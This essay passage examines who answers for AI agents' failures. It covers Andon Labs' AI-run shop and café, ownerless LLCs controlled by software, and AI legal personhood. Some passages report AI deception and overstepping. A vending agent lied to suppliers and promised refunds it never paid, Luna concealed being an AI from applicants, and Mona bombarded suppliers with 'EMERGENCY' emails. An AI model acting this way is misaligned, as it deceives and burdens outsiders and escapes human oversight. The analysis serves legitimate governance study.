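The definition leaves open whose reasons should count. An insurer's software could track the finance director's wish to pay less on claims. Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher, argues that a system should respond to good reasons, whether or not they motivate the people in charge. But if everyone has a good reason to want claims refused fairly, we can't use the software's response to that reason to identify who is responsible when it fails.

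### Being answerable without being to blame

Baum and colleagues deal with this problem by looking at the role of the person in charge of an agent, which largely determines what her advance instructions should protect. A research leader's instructions, for example, should protect the time she owes her students and the confidentiality of unpublished work.

Suppose her agent declines meeting requests for a week. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but most of them affect students, who tend to ask at short notice. She didn't make or foresee any of these decisions, but under this account she is still answerable for the pattern because her role required her to guard against such patterns. A neglected student can ask her to explain it.

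A supervisor who is answerable for a pattern of refusals owes an explanation, but she doesn't necessarily deserve blame. She may justify the pattern by showing that the refusals were right. Or she may have an excuse, if her instructions should have protected the students' meetings and she couldn't reasonably have known that they didn't. She deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

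More controversially, they argue that she owes the explanation even if she did everything her role required. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to such views, arguing that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author, replies that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. A confidential draft may leak in a way nobody imagined, but when she wrote the instructions, she knew that drafts can leak.

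What she answers for therefore depends on what went wrong:

- If her instructions and checks were reasonable and harm happened anyway, she owes an explanation but doesn't deserve blame.
- If she wrote careless instructions or didn't inspect the results, she may deserve blame.
- If the agent didn't follow good instructions, its provider has to answer.

More than one of these parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount divided among them. Neither Uber nor Vasquez is necessarily less responsible because the other also failed.

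This is a sensible way to find someone who must explain, but it doesn't fully fit a company, because Baum and colleagues discuss one person who instructs her own agent and leave out cases where several people share the supervision or an institution is in charge. In the claims service, the head of claims sets the limits and the supervisors work within them. The approach would naturally extend to having the head of claims answer for a bad rule on refusals and the supervisor answer for how she watched and what she did. In practice, however, an employer can easily turn a demand for an explanation into a punishment, and a supervisor who expects that will explain as little as possible.

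### What remains the supervisor's

After a failure, the insurer can judge the supervisor by imagining a competent colleague with the same screen, the same permissions and the same number of hours already worked. If most such colleagues would also have missed the error or failed to stop it, whoever designed the job is mainly to blame.

| What the supervisor had | What remains theirs | What belongs to the job's designers |
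|---|---|---|
| Time | Skipping a check they had time to make | Allowing three seconds for a check that takes ten minutes |
| Information | Ignoring a warning they had read and understood | Hiding the warning among routine emails |
| Authority | Not using a pause button they were free to use | Requiring permission from someone who is on a train |
| Workload | Choosing to watch a show | Leaving one person to watch an uneventful screen for hours |

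Planted errors can be used to estimate how often a competent colleague would have caught a real one. If the insurer's supervisors catch 60% of planted storm errors, missing one real error is almost no evidence that a supervisor is at fault. A long run of misses needs explaining, though the cause might be a broken screen.

The lead supervisor who needed the head of claims' permission to pause storm refusals had time and information but no authority, so whoever imposed that condition is responsible for the delay. If the supervisor knew that the head of claims had a deputy who could give permission, but didn't call, she is responsible for that omission. The insurer should then ask the same questions about the person who imposed the condition. If earlier supervisors had complained about it, that person knew of the danger and could have removed it with a one-line change to the rules.

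A supervisor who realises before anything goes wrong that nobody could do the job properly is still responsible for saying so. If a supervisor at an insurer tells the head of claims in writing that she can't check refusals in three seconds each, and the targets stay the same, most of the responsibility for errors she later misses moves to the head of claims. If supervisors keep quiet because the last one to complain lost her job, the insurer can't fairly blame them for their silence.

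## Deciding whether a business may run with no human decision-maker

A company whose supervisors can't realistically catch errors may wonder why it pays them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, has come close to running businesses without supervisors. In 2026 it put one agent in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

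### Andon Labs' shop and café

The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles and games. To buy something, a customer picks up a corded phone and tells Luna which item they are buying.

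Luna, the AI store manager, made some basic mistakes. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that it scheduled nobody to work on opening day and didn't tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a website's country menu.

Luna watches its staff through security cameras, and it tightened the rules on phones after seeing a worker use one during a quiet hour. But when an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, it only gave warnings and arranged training for months, having lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. To fill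 the vacancy, Luna recommended someone who had missed their first interview, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

One of the clerks at San Francisco's AI-run store told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and described Luna, its AI manager, as an AI with a checklist (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check the back room because going there would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Still, he calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

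The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited the baristas, according to Euronews (2026). Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In the same account, the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins.

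Neither business has made money. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The café started with more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. By early May it had made over $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Much of the budget had gone on setup. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

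These losses are weak evidence that an AI can't run a shop, because few human managers would do well under the same conditions. A store lead told a reporter that his employers would cover the rent and operations for three years and that "we're not pushing sales" (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)).

The errors also waste the time of people outside the business. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When Mona makes a mistake with an order, it often sends the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this unethical and thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. That seems right for a permit application, which is rare and takes a minute to check, but approving every email to a supplier would use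 up much of the time the agent is supposed to save.

### Who answers for Luna and Mona

Petersson says that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The company itself signed the three-year lease, which costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, nearly three times Luna's budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company also signed the Stockholm lease.

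Andon Labs also employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The company is legally responsible for the lease, the employees and the consequences, although *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs blog post in Luna's name, claims that the company gave Luna "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". If a shelf falls on a customer or a worker goes unpaid, that person can sue Andon Labs in the ordinary way.

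An academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be responsible if food safety failed at the café, according to UNB. Under EU food law, the duty falls fairly clearly on the person or company that controls the food business. It's less clear who would notice if the fridge broke, but presumably a barista would, just as the staff noticed the problem with the eggs. The workers in both businesses do some of the supervising without being called supervisors.

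Petersson also says the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This suggests that its working conditions were acceptable, but it doesn't mean that Swedish law accepts an AI as an employer, since the authorities had a company to deal with. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. Some of these people may be less careful than Andon Labs about leases and wages.

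### Bayern's memberless company

Company law usually requires human directors. A British company must have at least one, and every director of a Delaware corporation must be human. The American limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, known as members, can write almost any management system into a contract called the operating agreement.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility could produce a company with nobody in it:

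1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement says that the LLC will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The agreement also says that the LLC will continue to exist without members.
4. The person withdraws.

The software still has no legal status of its own, but it now controls an LLC, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The clause about continuing without members is essential, because a model law that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the agreement can change. In case a court disagrees, he offers a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so each always has a member.

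The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes. A court might well side with Scherer, since legislators who let owners design their own companies presumably did not mean to allow companies without owners. No court seems to have ruled on such a company. A state could require every LLC to have a human member, but other states might not follow. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, pointed out in 2018 that states compete to register companies, so one permissive state could be enough for such companies to form.

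The company would also struggle to open a bank account. American banks must normally identify at least one individual who controls a company before accepting it as a customer. Bayern suggested that banks could instead deal with anyone who knew the account's passcode, but that would require changing the rules. The company could use cryptocurrency instead of a bank account, but some landlords and electricity suppliers won't accept it.

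A founder could withdraw as a member of the LLC, giving up its profits, and still collect money from it under a contract, for example by charging it a monthly fee for the software. The founder would then have much of the income without being an owner or manager.

### Ownership when nobody is in charge

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers what would happen to ownership and oversight if production became fully automated. Owners delegate to managers because they can't write instructions for every event. For instance, a manager told to buy materials at a fixed price would miss a saving if the market price fell. When software can calculate the right decision, the manager's judgement is worth less, and owners could move routine work into separate entities that follow detailed written instructions. Fagan thinks machines might eventually do even the big-picture monitoring.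 Any remaining manager would resemble a trustee, who protects property, more than a director, who makes business decisions.

Fagan accepts that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, and that machines can't calculate every decision as long as some changes can't be foreseen. This is a large concession, because supervisors are most useful when something unforeseen happens.

The article's main concern is that people may lose track of who owns an automated business. Fagan imagines a newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. It would keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. A tax-filing service with a hidden owner might pay no tax on its income and undercut its competitors. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a similar problem with AI agents that create other agents unprompted, and suggests that nobody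 owns the new ones.

Fagan would apply old rules of property law:

- If someone can trace the AI to its originator, the originator owns it and what it produces.
- If its origin is untraceable but it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it belongs to them.
- If it runs on rented cloud servers, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it.
- If nobody thinks it worth claiming, a government or charity can offer a bounty.

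These rules would make someone responsible for paying the tax and maintaining the software, but they would do less for people the software has already harmed. If a new owner inherits the debts, nobody will want to claim a system that has injured people. If the debts don't pass to the new owner, the injured people are no better off. A bounty large enough to cover the debts would solve this, but taxpayers or donors would be paying for damage the original owner caused. Rewarding the first person to get in could also encourage people to break into systems whose owners have merely kept poor records.

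### Legal personhood for AI

Another solution is to make the AI a legal person, as a company is. It could then hold money from its earnings, and an injured person could claim from that fund without first working out whether the developer, the deployer or the user was at fault. Maritime law similarly lets a creditor sue a ship and have a court sell it. A supplier dealing with an AI agent would also know who owed the money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, partly so that they could compensate for the damage they caused. In 2020 the Parliament decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

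The contract argument for legal personhood is weak as long as a company is responsible for the agent. Under a law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract on behalf of whoever uses it, even if no person looks at the terms. When Luna orders candles, Andon Labs owes the money. Personhood would clarify the legal position mainly when the owner has disappeared, and legislators could instead make it harder for owners to disappear.

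The fund may also be empty. A ship has value that its owner can't easily move elsewhere, but a developer could give an AI person €10,000 and take everything it earns each month as a licence fee. If the AI then caused €300,000 of harm, the victims could share only €10,000 unless a court looked behind the arrangement. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use AI persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. Ordinary companies can lack assets too, but they have human directors whom a court can question, disqualify or sometimes imprison.

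Critics also object that punishing an AI deters nobody. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein replied in a 2024 paper that an AI able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people. This might work for an agent that plans consistently over the long term, but Andon Labs' experiments give some reason to doubt that agents do. Luna lost track of its attendance policy, so it might not remember a fine. According to Daily Sabah, an agent in an earlier vending machine experiment promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

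Pope Leo XIV raised a broader objection when he warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). The shell company is an example, because the law would name the AI as responsible while the person who set up the company kept the money.

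Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and inanimate objects. These laws may not prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person in it is the LLC. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and make owners and users responsible for the harm their systems cause. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026. A similar Missouri bill failed in 2025.

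### Substitutes for a human decision-maker

Lawmakers could instead let a business run without a human decision-maker on condition that something else does the human's work. The main candidates each cover a different part of it:

| Substitute | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance or capital | Pays for harm, up to a limit | Noticing a fault, stopping it and explaining it |
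| A registered human agent | Receives complaints and court papers, and can report to regulators | Monitoring; also stopping and correcting, unless the agent has the power and money |
| Legal limits built into the AI | Sets limits, blocks forbidden actions and keeps records | Noticing harm that no rule anticipated, and putting it right |

Required capital is the simplest of these, but a widespread fault can exhaust it, as the bike maker's bad weld did when it injured 40 cyclists. Compulsory insurance could provide more money, and an insurer might demand payment caps or regular tests before covering the business. Those conditions would be a form of supervision, although the insurer would be protecting its own money and might not mind a fault that cost it nothing. Compulsory insurance would also require insurers willing to cover AI.

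American LLCs must already have a registered agent, but this is often a firm that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies and knows nothing about their work. A claimant would at least have an address to write to. To do more, the registered human would need access to the company's records, a way to pause the software and a budget for repairing harm, much like the accountable people in medicine and banking. But a person with those powers is a human decision-maker. Without those powers, the registered human risks being paid to sign documents and then blamed for harm they could not prevent.

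The most elaborate proposal comes from Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but can't show who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would fill it by registering each agent and tying it to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would also carry machine-readable legal instruments, such as contracts. Software would evaluate these as the agent acted, taking account of the law in force at the time. The design includes a "legal kill switch" for withdrawing the agent's authority.

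Checks like these could be fast enough to stop an action such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. They would also give an inquiry better records than most companies keep. Blycha and colleagues add that many deployers may not be able to use agents at all if they become strictly liable for them without tools to manage and insure the risk.

Much of the law, however, is hard to turn into automated checks. Software can easily enforce a cap on payments, but applying an insurer's duty to settle claims within a reasonable time requires a judgment about what is reasonable. The paper lists testing the architecture in practice as an open question and participants outside the framework as a limit. There is also a gap under Bayern's argument, because an LLC is a legal person and an agent tied to a memberless LLC might therefore satisfy the registration requirement with no human behind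 it. To close that gap, the registration rules would also have to require a human.

The invented insurer couldn't dismiss all its decision-makers even if it adopted every substitute, because EU rules require at least two suitably qualified people to run an insurance company. But suppose it could, and the faulty update arrived on a Friday evening. The built-in limit on refusals would stop the service within an hour, the required capital would probably cover the few claims wrongly refused by then, and the registered agent could receive the complaints. Somebody would still have to work out whether a fault or a storm had caused the rise in refusals, decide that the renewed policies were valid, and reopen the claims. Another AI agent might do this well, but if it misread the renewals as the claims software had, it would restart the service and continue refusing valid claims.
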